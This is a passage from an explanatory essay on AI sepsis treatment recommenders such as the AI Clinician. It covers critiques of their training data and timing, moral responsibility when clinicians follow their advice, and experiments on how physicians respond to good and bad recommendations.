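Their formal estimates were also shaky. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the treatment that the learned policy recommended at every step. Those 25 stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour windows, compared with 13 for patients in general. The AI Clinician's developers softened their policy to keep more patients in the calculation, so their own number will differ. But short-stay patients match the policy most easily, and they are a poor guide to how it would treat someone who is ill for days.

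In February 2019, Jeter, Josef and colleagues published a stronger critique, *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They rebuilt the system from its published description, using records from 5,366 Boston patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the records into one-hour windows instead of four-hour ones. In one patient they plotted, mean arterial pressure stayed below 65 mm Hg for much of a 15-hour period, and their version of the system recommended no treatment. They attributed this to the evaluation method, which largely leaves out cases where the policy differs from what doctors did, and to the reward, which does not increase when blood pressure is restored.

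Komorowski and colleagues correctly replied the next month that this was a different model trained on a small and unusual part of the data, and that a single "cherry-picked" patient proves nothing about the AI Clinician. They also questioned the example itself, because they thought some outside factor must explain why the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor.

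The doctors may have agreed with the family to limit treatment, or the pressure sensor may have been faulty. But two teams of specialists disagreed about the same patient, and neither could say why the doctors had acted as they did, which shows how little can be learned from the record. A model trained on such records lacks the same information.

The critics also worried that the AI Clinician might have learned to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues defended the general idea of giving low vasopressor doses to more patients, citing a randomised trial in which early norepinephrine controlled shock more often. They conceded that this first model could have learned some incorrect decisions.

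### Treatments matched to the wrong moment

Jeter and colleagues describe how, within one four-hour window, a patient's blood pressure can plummet, a doctor can start a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover. The summary of that window may then show a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor.

Seven years later, Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo showed that most of the field makes the mistake behind this example. Their paper, "Off by a beat", appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in May 2026. In an invented case, a patient's mean arterial pressure is 52 at 8:00. The doctor starts norepinephrine at 8:30, and the pressure quickly settles at 72 and stays there until noon. The average from 8:00 to noon is 69.5. Many developers pair that average with the norepinephrine dose from the same four hours, as if the doctor had seen a pressure of 69.5 and decided to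 start the drug.

The pressure averaged 69.5 because the doctor started the drug at 8:30. The software can't summarize the window until noon, so later data end up explaining her earlier choice. The task is different when a hospital uses the system. At noon, the software has a summary of the morning and must recommend a dose for the afternoon, which the doctor has not yet given.

Developers can easily fix this by shifting the treatments by one step, so that the summary from 8:00 to noon is paired with the treatment from noon to 4:00. The software then learns from events in the same order as they will occur at the bedside.

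About 80% of the papers that Tang's team examined had the flaw, according to Emory University, where Tang works. One was Tang's own, from his time as a graduate student. The researchers found that flawed systems would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. This does not mean nearly half of patients, because some states are far more common than others.

The error is hard to notice because developers usually prepare their test data the same way as their training data, so a policy trained on misaligned records is also tested on misaligned records and scores well. Testing on a second hospital's records doesn't help if the same software prepares them.

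In simulations by Tang and colleagues, systems with the flaw did not change mortality, while corrected systems lowered it by 8–10%. The simulations used real clinical data, but no patient received treatment from either version. A simulator built from hospital records can inherit the confounding in those records, so the 8–10% figure is better evidence that alignment matters than of how many lives a corrected system would save.

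The AI Clinician probably has this flaw, though the evidence is indirect. Emory's account does not name the affected papers. Jeter and colleagues assume in their example that the AI Clinician pairs a treatment with the summary of the four-hour window in which it was given. Komorowski and colleagues defended the four-hour windows in their reply but did not dispute that pairing. Another team could check this in the developers' public code.

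If the flaw is there, it could explain the AI Clinician's best-known recommendation, that many more patients should receive vasopressors. In the data, patients whose blood pressure had already recovered on a vasopressor would look like patients who had good pressure, were then given the drug, and did well. The system could therefore have learned to give the drug to patients whose pressure was good without it. The 2018 results can't show whether its preference for vasopressors is sound or a result of this flaw.

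### How long a window should be

Correcting the alignment creates another problem, which Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) demonstrated in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. They studied insulin infusions in intensive care, where staff measure a patient's blood glucose and then adjust the dose. Suppose both happen in the same time window, between 8:00 and noon. The corrected method pairs the new dose with glucose readings from before 8:00 and treats the high reading that prompted the change as if it came afterward. Frost and colleagues report that this reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of the measurement-and-adjustment pairs, and that reversals were more common with longer windows.

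Shifting the treatments stops a system from using later data to explain an earlier decision, but it can't recover the order of events inside a window, which is lost in averaging. Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the actual times of clinicians' decisions and using a form of reinforcement learning that allows for uneven gaps between them.

To measure the effect of this averaging, the researchers used a simulator of 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A software agent acted as a competent clinician, making decisions at irregular intervals. The researchers trained three algorithms on these decisions, first with the original timing and then with the records resampled at various intervals, and tested the resulting policies on the virtual patients. With four-hour windows, all three performed worse than the simulated clinician. The worst result was 60% below that of the policies trained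 on the original timing. An evaluation on the same four-hour records would have overstated their performance, since evaluations of this kind predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Results were very similar in a simple navigation task, in which an agent steers around hazards on a grid.

None of this involved sepsis. The simulated clinician made decisions at random times, whereas a real doctor comes back sooner when a patient is getting worse. Frost and colleagues tested only algorithms that learn without first building a model of how patients move between states, but the AI Clinician builds one. So the 60% figure doesn't transfer. The warning about evaluation is harder to dismiss, because in their review of 50 healthcare studies that used this kind of learning, 43 had resampled their data and 45 had relied entirely on retrospective evaluation.

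The direct evidence in sepsis is milder. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same group of Boston patients, with the treatments already shifted by one step. One- and two-hour windows produced the best and most stable policies under one of the two training methods, but the pattern changed under the other. Sun and Tang had to judge the policies from past records, which gets harder as windows get shorter. Three days of care contain 18 four-hour decisions or 72 one-hour decisions, and a patient's weight in the evaluation is the product of one ratio per decision. Sun and Tang capped the weights to keep the comparison workable.

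Nobody has shown that a system with a one-hour window would treat septic patients better than one with a four-hour window. But developers inherited the four-hour window from the AI Clinician and mostly kept it without checking. Hospitals could at least tell doctors about the window. A doctor who knows that the advice reflects an average over the past four hours can discount it if her patient's blood pressure fell ten minutes ago.

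### Records from another hospital

A system also depends on how a hospital keeps its records. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions in the eRI database. Somebody has to decide which labels count. If the software misses one, a patient on norepinephrine appears to be managing without it. Many of the hospitals the team excluded had recorded prescriptions but not the changing rate of the infusion pump. A system installed in such a hospital would lack one of its main inputs.

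Jeter and colleagues found a worrying difference between the two databases. Receiving about 1.2 litres less fluid than the AI Clinician recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality among the Boston patients, but made no apparent difference among the eRI patients. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test group was small, which makes its results noisy, and that doctors themselves don't know whether restricting fluid is harmful.

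They also pointed out that the comparison used each patient's average dose gap, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. This flaw weakens the critics' case and also the original graph, because the AI Clinician's developers had used the same averages.

Using the AI Clinician in an emergency department would be a bigger change, because it learned from intensive care patients, who usually have several hours of blood results and charted treatment. Someone who arrived twenty minutes ago has very little of that data. The software would have to fill in the missing values, and the nearest of its 750 states might describe a quite different kind of patient. Nguyen and colleagues warn that even within one hospital, changes in practice over time can make a model less accurate.

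### Changing one measurement at a time

Developers can find some faults by altering a patient's data and checking how the recommendation changes. Ren and Liao (2026) presented such an audit, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, at the November meeting of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). They changed patients' measurements and compared each model's response with what a doctor would expect from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines.

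One model, the Medical Decision Transformer, lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose. Lactate tends to build up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, so a rising level usually means the patient is getting worse. High lactate doesn't prove that a patient needs more vasopressor, but a dose that falls steadily as the patient deteriorates needs an explanation. The responses of a second model, which had added safeguards against confounding and poorly supported treatments, made physiological sense.

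Ren and Liao are concerned about what they call toxic mimicry, where a model copies a harmful pattern from past care. When doctors and a family agree to stop treatment and keep a dying patient comfortable, the record shows very abnormal measurements and falling doses. A model that imitates doctors can learn to withdraw treatment from other patients with similar measurements. The usual tests don't catch this, because a model scores well on them by imitating doctors closely. The AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients whose treatment had been withdrawn before training the model, but they could exclude only those they could identify from the data.

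The audit covered two models and one database, and the AI Clinician was not among them. But the test takes fairly little work and doesn't require anyone to understand the inside of the model, so a hospital could ask for the results before buying a system. A doctor can't easily run the same test at the bedside, because she sees one recommendation for a patient whose lactate is 6, and not what the system would have recommended if it were 2.

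### What the doctor could notice

The 71-year-old's doctor has several ways to catch a mistake. If the screen shows the inputs, she can see that the software has the wrong weight for her patient, or no record of the two litres of fluid already given. She knows the patient's heart pumped more strongly when she raised the patient's legs, and she can ask whether the system had that information. She would question a recommendation to stop norepinephrine at a blood pressure of 57. After several months, she and her colleagues might notice that the system keeps recommending vasopressors for patients whose blood pressure is fine.

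The recommendation she actually received is much harder to fault. Giving no more fluid and raising the norepinephrine dose is a reasonable choice for a patient with low blood pressure and a history of heart failure. It would look just as reasonable if the system had learned it from patients whose doctors held back fluid for unrecorded reasons, or from doses matched to the wrong four-hour period. A different random grouping of the same patients might have produced the opposite advice. The developers could check the grouping and the timing, but the doctor could not detect a problem with either at the bedside, however careful she was. If her patient's pressure rises over the next hour, she will have another reason to trust the system, even though more norepinephrine normally raises pressure whether or not the recommendation was sound.

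## If the clinician has the final say, what control is lost and who is morally responsible?

Suppose a doctor follows an AI system's recommendation to give a 71-year-old sepsis patient no more fluid and raise the norepinephrine by 50%. Two days later the patient dies of kidney failure, and a colleague who reviews the case thinks another half litre of fluid would have helped. The doctor signed the order, so the chart names her as the person who decided. But she had no way to tell that the advice was wrong, so it is less clear that she deserves the blame.

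In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, published in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) set out an argument about cases of this kind, using the AI Clinician as their example. Habli is a computer scientist who works on safety, Lawton works for a hospital trust in Bradford, and Porter is a philosopher. They discuss moral responsibility, meaning whether others can fairly hold a person to account for what she did. They leave legal liability aside, since a person can be morally responsible without being legally liable, and vice versa.

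### Accepting a dose and working one out

The argument uses two conditions for moral responsibility that go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that a person had enough control over the act. The epistemic condition requires that she understood the act and its likely consequences well enough. Failing either one normally excuses her, unless she lost control through recklessness or was ignorant through negligence. For example, a doctor who never looked at the patient isn't excused by not knowing that the patient's legs were swollen.

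Laid out step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for a decision only if she meets both conditions for it.
2. A treatment recommender splits a dosing decision in two. The software interprets the patient's data and produces a dose, and the clinician accepts or rejects it.
3. The clinician meets both conditions for accepting or rejecting the dose.
4. She meets neither for the interpretation. She can't change the calculation once it is running, she can't be sure it reflects what she wants for the patient, and she often can't tell how it led to this dose.
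5. It is therefore uncertain how far others can fairly hold her accountable if the recommended dose harms the patient.

This conclusion is modest and does not absolve the doctor of moral responsibility. Habli and colleagues think step 3 is weaker in practice than in theory, because a heavy workload and a growing habit of relying on the software both affect her choices.

A recommender takes over part of the doctor's job of deciding what data mean for her patient, which Habli and colleagues call the interpretation of data. Doctors have always depended on things they neither control nor fully understand, and few could explain how the machine that measures lactate works. But that machine only supplies a number, and the doctor still decides what the number means.

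A better objection is that the argument overstates how much doctors know when they work without AI. In *How AI might be throwing moral responsibility in healthcare off balance*, a 2020 University of York blog post, Habli describes an intensive-care clinician who considers all the available information before giving fluid and understands what may follow. Clinicians treating sepsis rarely know that much. The guideline panel rates much of the evidence on fluids as weak. Doctors may not even know their own reasons. Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) concede in *Mind the Gaps* that clinicians' explanations of their decisions may be partly rationalisation after the fact.

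The epistemic condition for moral responsibility can't require a doctor to know which dose is best, because then nobody treating sepsis would meet it. But a doctor who held back fluid on her own judgment can say she was worried about the patient's heart, and a colleague can argue with her. If she held it back because the software recommended that, she can explain why she trusted the software, but she can't give the reason for the dose.

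### Swollen legs, a strange blood result and a sudden change of dose

Habli and colleagues give three examples of how the software's interpretation could differ from a clinician's.

In one example, Burton and colleagues describe a patient who loses water in ways that no one can record electronically, such as through the skin and breath. They say the system could then suggest more fluid for someone who any clinician can see is already waterlogged. But unrecorded losses should push the system towards giving less fluid, because the chart would overstate how much the patient has retained. The example works better without these losses, since a doctor can see swollen legs and hear fluid in the lungs and the software can't. More generally, Burton and colleagues argue that clinicians combine the patient's history, a physical examination and the recorded numbers, while the AI Clinician has only the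 numbers.

Another example is a blood result so abnormal that a clinician would ignore it, because someone probably made a mistake when taking the sample, testing it or copying down the result. Suppose a patient is sitting up and talking, but her lactate apparently jumps from 2 to 11 in an hour. A doctor would send another sample. Unless the developers have written a rule for such cases, the software processes the 11 like any other result and may assign her to the same state as patients who are dying.

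The third example follows from the Markov assumption. Since the AI Clinician ignores a patient's earlier states, it could recommend a sudden large change in a vasopressor dose where a doctor would usually adjust it gradually. Doctors sometimes leave a treatment unchanged for too long, which researchers call clinical inertia, but Habli and colleagues point out that inertia isn't always harmful. Burton and colleagues add that the AI Clinician's method can't learn this kind of steadiness from the data, so developers would have to program it in.

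These examples show that the doctor doesn't control the interpretation. They are weaker evidence that she can't prevent the harm, because she could catch all three mistakes at the bedside by looking at the patient's legs, repeating the blood test, and comparing the new dose with the old one. If she gives another litre of fluid to a visibly swollen patient because the system recommended it, she is at least partly to blame.

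The argument is strongest for faults the clinician could not have found, such as mistimed doses in the training data or unrecorded reasons for past doctors' decisions. Her ignorance of these isn't negligent, so the epistemic condition excuses her for at least that part of what went wrong.

### Independent judgement or blind acceptance

Habli and colleagues argue that having a clinician make the final decision does not secure accountability, even if the system only gives advice, because it leaves her with two bad options. She can take the time to form her own opinion about the right treatment, in which case the system adds little. Or she can accept the advice blindly, which further weakens her control and understanding.

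Others have noticed the same difficulty. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and remarks in a footnote that nobody would need the machine if a human expert could check every diagnosis. Choudhury (2022), in *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that clinicians who alone take the blame for harm will follow AI only when it agrees with them and with the standard protocol. The paper draws on a survey of 265 practising American clinicians, and the answers it quotes are about who should take the blame. They show clinicians anxious not to be held responsible for a faulty system, but they don't show what a clinician does with a particular recommendation.

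The dilemma may be incomplete. Its first option, in which the doctor always forms her own opinion, is bad only if the system is meant to save her the work of thinking. The AI Clinician's developers aimed instead to find better doses for individual patients. Habli and colleagues themselves list a benefit that remains under this option. Clinicians get distracted and leave treatments unchanged, whereas the software produces a new recommendation every four hours. A recommendation that differs from the current dose can prompt a doctor to reassess a patient she hasn't thought about for hours.

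A second opinion can also improve a decision, but only under certain conditions. Suppose a doctor makes 100 decisions between more fluid and more vasopressor. She picks the better option in 80 of them, the system also recommends it in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right in 64 cases, both be wrong in 4, and disagree in 32. Each is right in half of the disagreements, so the doctor gets 80 right whether she always follows the system or always ignores it. If she instead re-examines the patient whenever they disagree, and picks the better option in 24 of those 32 cases, her total rises to 88.

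The whole gain comes from what the clinician does after she and the system disagree. She can repeat the leg raise or check the inputs, but she usually can't ask for the system's reasons. Assuming that her mistakes and the system's are unrelated is also optimistic, because the system learned from doctors' records and may share their blind spots. The more the mistakes overlap, the fewer useful disagreements there will be. She also won't find out later who was right.

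Partial checking takes less time than forming a full opinion. The doctor confirms the patient's weight and the fluid already given, glances at the legs, asks whether the new dose is a big jump, and repeats any blood test whose result doesn't fit the patient. These checks take a couple of minutes, apart from the wait for a repeated test. They would catch all three mistakes that Habli and colleagues describe, but not the unrecorded reasons or the mistimed doses.

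She could also ask a colleague. Unlike the software, a consultant who recommends a dose over the phone can explain it and be held responsible for it afterwards. But a doctor with ten patients would get one recommendation per patient every four hours, or 60 a day, and at the rate in the example she would disagree with about 19 of them. Few intensive care units could spare a second doctor for that many conversations, so she would have to save them for the disagreements that worry her most.

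The strongest way out of the dilemma is for doctors to accept advice without checking it when they have good reason to trust it. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms they don't understand, and this isn't considered blind trust because trials have shown that the drugs help patients like theirs. If a randomised trial had shown that patients do better when doctors follow a recommender, a doctor could rely on it in much the same way and would know enough about the likely consequences. No such trial of a sepsis recommender exists. For now, a doctor who follows one without checking its advice has only retrospective estimates to go on, so the second half of the dilemma holds for her.

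Patients generally trust that their doctor wishes them well, but Habli and colleagues note that this goodwill has no bearing on what a program calculates. They think a patient could reasonably ask why the doctor followed the recommendation. A doctor who examined the patient and found that the recommendation fitted has a decent answer, but "the system suggested it" is a poor one until somebody has tested the system properly.

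### Developers, safety engineers and hospitals

If the doctor is only partly responsible, the people who built the system are the next candidates. Habli and colleagues want to include developers and safety engineers in judgments of moral responsibility, but hold that no one involved robustly meets the traditional conditions for it.

Their argument about developers rests on what Burton and colleagues call the semantic gap, the difference between what people want a system to do and what they manage to specify. Everyone wants the AI Clinician to treat and cure the patient, but its developers could only specify a rule for choosing actions that are likely to lead to higher-scoring states. Developers can also hardly be sure that the system does what it should, because specialists disagree about the right treatment. Doctors differ from one another, best practice changes, and nurses adjust the infusions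 minute by minute within a plan that doctors set.

Safety engineers have a related problem. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) describes their traditional method, in which they define the system's boundaries, list the ways it could cause harm, rate each risk, add safety functions, and test the result against the requirements. This works for an infusion pump, because an engineer can set it to deliver 5 mL and measure whether it does. But she has no such correct answer for how much fluid a septic patient needs at a given time. Habli and colleagues conclude that she can't properly assess the risk to patients, a failure of understanding, and that she struggles to reduce it, a failure of control. This is one reason they want engineers to keep revising the safety argument after a system is in use.

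The paper says less about hospitals, mentioning the effect of workload and the wider debate about how to divide accountability between clinicians and their organisations. But a hospital decides whether to install the system, which patients to use it for, what training to provide, and how many patients each doctor looks after. Even if it doesn't understand the model, it can easily find out that nobody has tested the model in a randomised trial.

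Nobody robustly meets the conditions for responsibility if each person must control and understand everything between the patient's data and the harm. But by that standard, hardly anyone in a large hospital is responsible for anything. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that modern technology already has a "problem of many hands", and that delegating a task to another person also creates some gap. The developers of the AI Clinician can answer for the many choices they did control, including the reward, the four-hour window and the selection of one version out of 500, even though they can't answer for every dose.

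Burton and colleagues suggest that a system's makers could gain more control during design by using reflective equilibrium, a method borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. A team that includes people with clinical and technical knowledge makes judgments about particular cases, compares them with its wider principles and beliefs, and revises both until they fit together. For a sepsis system, the team might discuss whether the patient's history should count, how to handle different causes of sepsis, and what to do about busy doctors who rely on the system too much. This would make choices such as the reward more deliberate, so that someone could defend them later. It would not recover reasons that doctors never recorded. Burton and colleagues also say that the method, as they describe it, does not cover what happens after the design stage.

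### Machines that keep learning

Matthias introduced the idea that a machine could cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts with ordinary machines, whose manuals describe how they will behave. An operator who uses such a machine as directed can predict what it will do and takes responsibility for the results. If it behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible.

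Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the software had changed its own settings since installation. The people in the building didn't control it either. Matthias argues that blaming anyone would be unjust because nobody had enough control. He concludes that society faces a responsibility gap, since it won't give up such machines. He singles out reinforcement learning because it learns by trial and error while in use, which makes some errors unavoidable.

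Matthias's argument mostly does not apply to the AI Clinician, even though the system uses reinforcement learning. Its developers trained it on stored records, and the finished table of 750 recommendations stays the same until someone replaces it. The developers can therefore check each recommendation before a hospital switches the system on. The argument would become relevant if a hospital let a recommender update itself from its own patients. Porter and colleagues warn that copies of such a system would diverge, and that engineers would struggle to tell a design error from something a copy had learned.

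Matthias also argues that experts often can't supervise these machines because the machine has better information or works too fast. In intensive care, however, the doctor is nearby, has hours between recommendations, and has some information that the software lacks.

His argument about statistics is less convincing. He says that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, this doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. But in medicine, when a doctor prescribes a drug that helps most patients and one patient has a rare bad reaction, people usually regard it as a misfortune, provided the doctor had good evidence and watched for trouble. Statistical evidence can show that giving a particular dose was reasonable, even though it can't show that the dose was right.

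Burton and colleagues accept that the gap is narrower for an advisory system like the AI Clinician than for a self-driving car, because a human carries out the final decision. They think it still arises because explaining the system and specifying what it should do are both difficult. This seems right, but the reason differs from Matthias's. The AI Clinician is predictable, since anyone with the table can look up what it will recommend, but people can't tell whether the recommendation is good for the patient.

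### Tracing responsibility to earlier choices

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a more useful account for this purpose, although they wrote mainly about weapons. Like Habli and colleagues, they argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. A person can be present and able to intervene but lack the information to do so sensibly, or have no influence on the parts of the process that matter most. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

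Tracking requires the system to respond to the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. The test is whether its output would change if a relevant fact were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it was given but would have misclassified a husky in the snow. In the case of the 71-year-old, if nobody entered the result of her leg raise, the system would have made the same recommendation whatever the result, so it was not tracking a fact that her doctor rightly considered important.

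But the condition applies to the people and the software together. The doctor knows the result of the leg raise, and if she is willing to override the dose because of it, she and the software together track it. This supports giving clinicians the final say, but only for facts they can observe and have time to act on. She can't make up for a fact that she doesn't know and the software doesn't have.

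Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for its effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off, or have someone check for him, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. Designers have a duty not to make that check impossible or unduly difficult.

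Applied to sepsis, the answer depends on what went wrong:

| Fault | Who could have acted earlier |
|---|---|
| The system recommends fluid for a visibly waterlogged patient | The doctor or nurse, by looking; the hospital, if it left them no time to look |
| The record omits two litres the patient has already had | The doctor, by checking the inputs; the hospital, by testing its data feed |
| The developers matched doses to the wrong four hours | The developers, by checking their code; the hospital, by asking whether they had |
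| Earlier doctors held back fluid for reasons they never recorded | Nobody, for this patient; the developers and hospital, by waiting for a trial |

Tracing works well for the first three faults, but blame for the third, the timing error, depends on when the developer made it. In 2026, Tang's team showed how common the error was, and a developer who doesn't check for it now is negligent. In 2018, most of the field made the same mistake without noticing, so it is harder to blame anyone for making it then, although the AI Clinician's critics described in 2019 how it could happen.

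Responsibility for the last fault is hard to assign because no one could have known that the recommendation for this patient was wrong. But researchers have known for years that unrecorded reasons can mislead these systems, and a hospital that installs one without a trial takes that risk on behalf of its patients. It can be responsible for taking the risk even though it couldn't have foreseen this death. If a good trial had shown a benefit and the hospital had monitored the system carefully, the same death might be nobody's fault, as with the rare drug reaction.

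Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe how a real gap in responsibility can open. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that duty but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Responsibility requires both knowing the limits and accepting the duty, and no single person does both. A sepsis recommender could easily create the same gap. Its developers know the evidence is weak and trust the clinician to use her judgment, while the clinician accepts responsibility for the dose and assumes that any system in her hospital must have passed serious testing. A hospital can prevent this with fairly little effort by telling its doctors what the evidence is and naming someone who understands the system and answers for its use.

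### Is there a gap at all?

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption, shared by optimists and pessimists, that technology creates a responsibility gap, where no one is responsible for a harm. Kiener (2025) accepts that AI poses a serious problem about responsibility but argues that it is the opposite of a gap, because many people are responsible for the harm.

Kiener's description fits most of the faults in the table better than Matthias's. It is also closer to Habli and colleagues' view than it first appears, since several people may be partly responsible for a harm even when nobody is fully responsible. But sharing responsibility doesn't determine what each person has to do. If a doctor, a nurse, two developers and a hospital manager each bear some responsibility, the patient's family may hear five honest but partial explanations, with each person pointing to someone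 else.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Separating knowledge from control helps here. The doctor has plenty of control over the final dose because she can refuse it, but she lacks knowledge, so a more prominent override button would not help much.

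*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers another proposal for closing a gap, that someone can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so. A hospital could announce in advance that it will answer for harm that results when doctors follow the recommender in good faith. The family would then know who owes them an explanation, and the hospital would have a reason to monitor the system. But the announcement would not give anyone the control or understanding they lacked when the patient was treated, so it can't make anyone blameworthy afterwards. This approach also suits a hospital or a manufacturer better than a doctor, who may have had no say in whether the system was installed.

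Some clinicians in Choudhury's survey wanted patients to sign a waiver before anyone uses AI in their care. That would move the burden to the patient, who has the least control and understanding and may be unconscious in septic shock.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. This is somewhat appealing for tragic choices, such as which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed, where a person may feel guilty for years whatever she decides. The choice between fluid and norepinephrine, by contrast, is usually hard because nobody knows which will work better for this patient, and a hospital that expects no one to answer for the result has less reason to find out.

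## Do clinicians notice and correct bad recommendations?

A clinician's final say protects patients from bad advice only if she notices it and chooses something better. The main concern is over-reliance, which means following advice she should have rejected, but she can also reject advice that would have helped. Three experiments published between 2023 and 2026 tested how intensive-care clinicians respond to fluid and vasopressor recommendations. They used mannequins or old patient records, so the clinicians' decisions did not affect any patient's treatment.

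*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of one system's advice and then tested what physicians did with it. This preprint, dated 16 October, is the newest of the three studies and has the most participants.

### Better on average, weaker in complex cases

Unlike the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning, the system in this study bases its recommendations on what happened to similar patients. A neural network summarises the patient's condition and finds the 100 most similar cases in the records of other Boston patients. The software groups those cases by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest in-hospital death rate. It chooses among 12 treatments, which combine four ways of managing fluid (a diuretic, no fluid, up to one litre, or more than one litre)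 with three levels of vasopressor (none, one drug, or several).

This is easier to follow than a table of 750 states, but it has some of the same weaknesses. A hundred cases spread over 12 treatments leave about eight per treatment, so a single death can change the recommendation. Confounding is also a risk. In the study's sample screen, the system recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors because similar patients treated this way were less likely to die, but doctors usually wean patients who are already recovering, which could explain the lower death rate.

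The researchers tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients they had kept out of training. They used weighted importance sampling, as the AI Clinician's developers did. Survival counted for 15 points and death for minus 15, with small adjustments for changes in organ failure. The system's policy scored 2.97 points more than the doctors in the records (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). They then repeated the comparison for patients who met each of four definitions of a complex case.

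| Patients | System's score minus doctors' score | Was the advantage significantly smaller than in other patients? |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.97 | |
| Very different treatments looked plausible | −1.43 | Yes |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | −2.98 | Yes |
| At least four treatments looked plausible | −1.70 | No |
| High organ-failure score | +2.37 | No |

The scores suggest that the system's advantage over doctors shrinks when the patient's signs conflict or the options diverge, while severe illness alone made almost no difference. The confidence intervals for all four groups include zero, so the negative scores don't show that the system was worse than doctors in complex cases. These estimates are tentative because they have the usual problems of off-policy evaluation, including doctors' unrecorded reasons. If the pattern is real, the system's advantage is smaller in complex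 cases, which is where clinicians in the team's earlier interviews said they most wanted help.

### Six difficult cases

Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians completed an online experiment. Each read four to six written cases based on real patients and chosen for their difficulty. One case described a 71-year-old man with heart failure and an infected gallbladder who was on two vasopressors, had received three litres of fluid in a day, and needed increasing ventilator support.

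For each case, the physicians chose one of 14 to 16 plans for the next four hours. Five experienced specialists had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the system's advice. The researchers called a plan optimal if it had the highest rating for that case.

The study software randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice. It also withheld the advice in one randomly chosen case per physician, to show how the physician performed without it.

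| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation was poor in most of these cases. The simulated 31.8% suggests that it was optimal in about two of the six. Physicians who saw it still did far better than they would have by following it. They also did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less prescriptive advice to leave physicians freer to think for themselves.

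However, none of the three formats differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). So the experiment shows that these physicians' decisions were not as bad as the bad advice they received, but it doesn't establish that the advice helped them. The researchers had originally planned to compare the full seven-point ratings, but switched to the share of optimal decisions because it is easier to interpret. On the original measure, the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid is only just significant (p = 0.049 instead of 0.002).

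The physicians over-relied on some of the advice. When the system suggested poor options to consider, physicians chose one of them in 17.8% of decisions, compared with 1.8% among physicians who had not seen them. When the system warned against a good treatment, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. When the system gave a single recommendation, the share who chose exactly that plan rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and Sivaraman and colleagues found that this rise did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

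A physician who rejects a bad recommendation may well replace it with another bad plan. In the cases studied, unaided physicians missed the best-rated plans more than half the time and chose an average of 7.7 different plans per case, although over 90% of them had worked in intensive care for at least five years.

The results also come from only six written cases, all of them hard. Most of the physicians worked at academic hospitals, and all had agreed to take part in a study about AI. With ordinary patients, the system's advice would probably be better and the physicians would need it less.

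### Moving part of the way

To explain how physicians did so much better than the advice, the researchers looked at how far each decision was from the recommended plan. They placed the plans on a grid with fluid on one axis and vasopressors on the other. A plan is adjacent to the recommendation if it matches on one axis and is one step away on the other. For example, if the system recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, keeping the fluid the same and starting one vasopressor is an adjacent plan.

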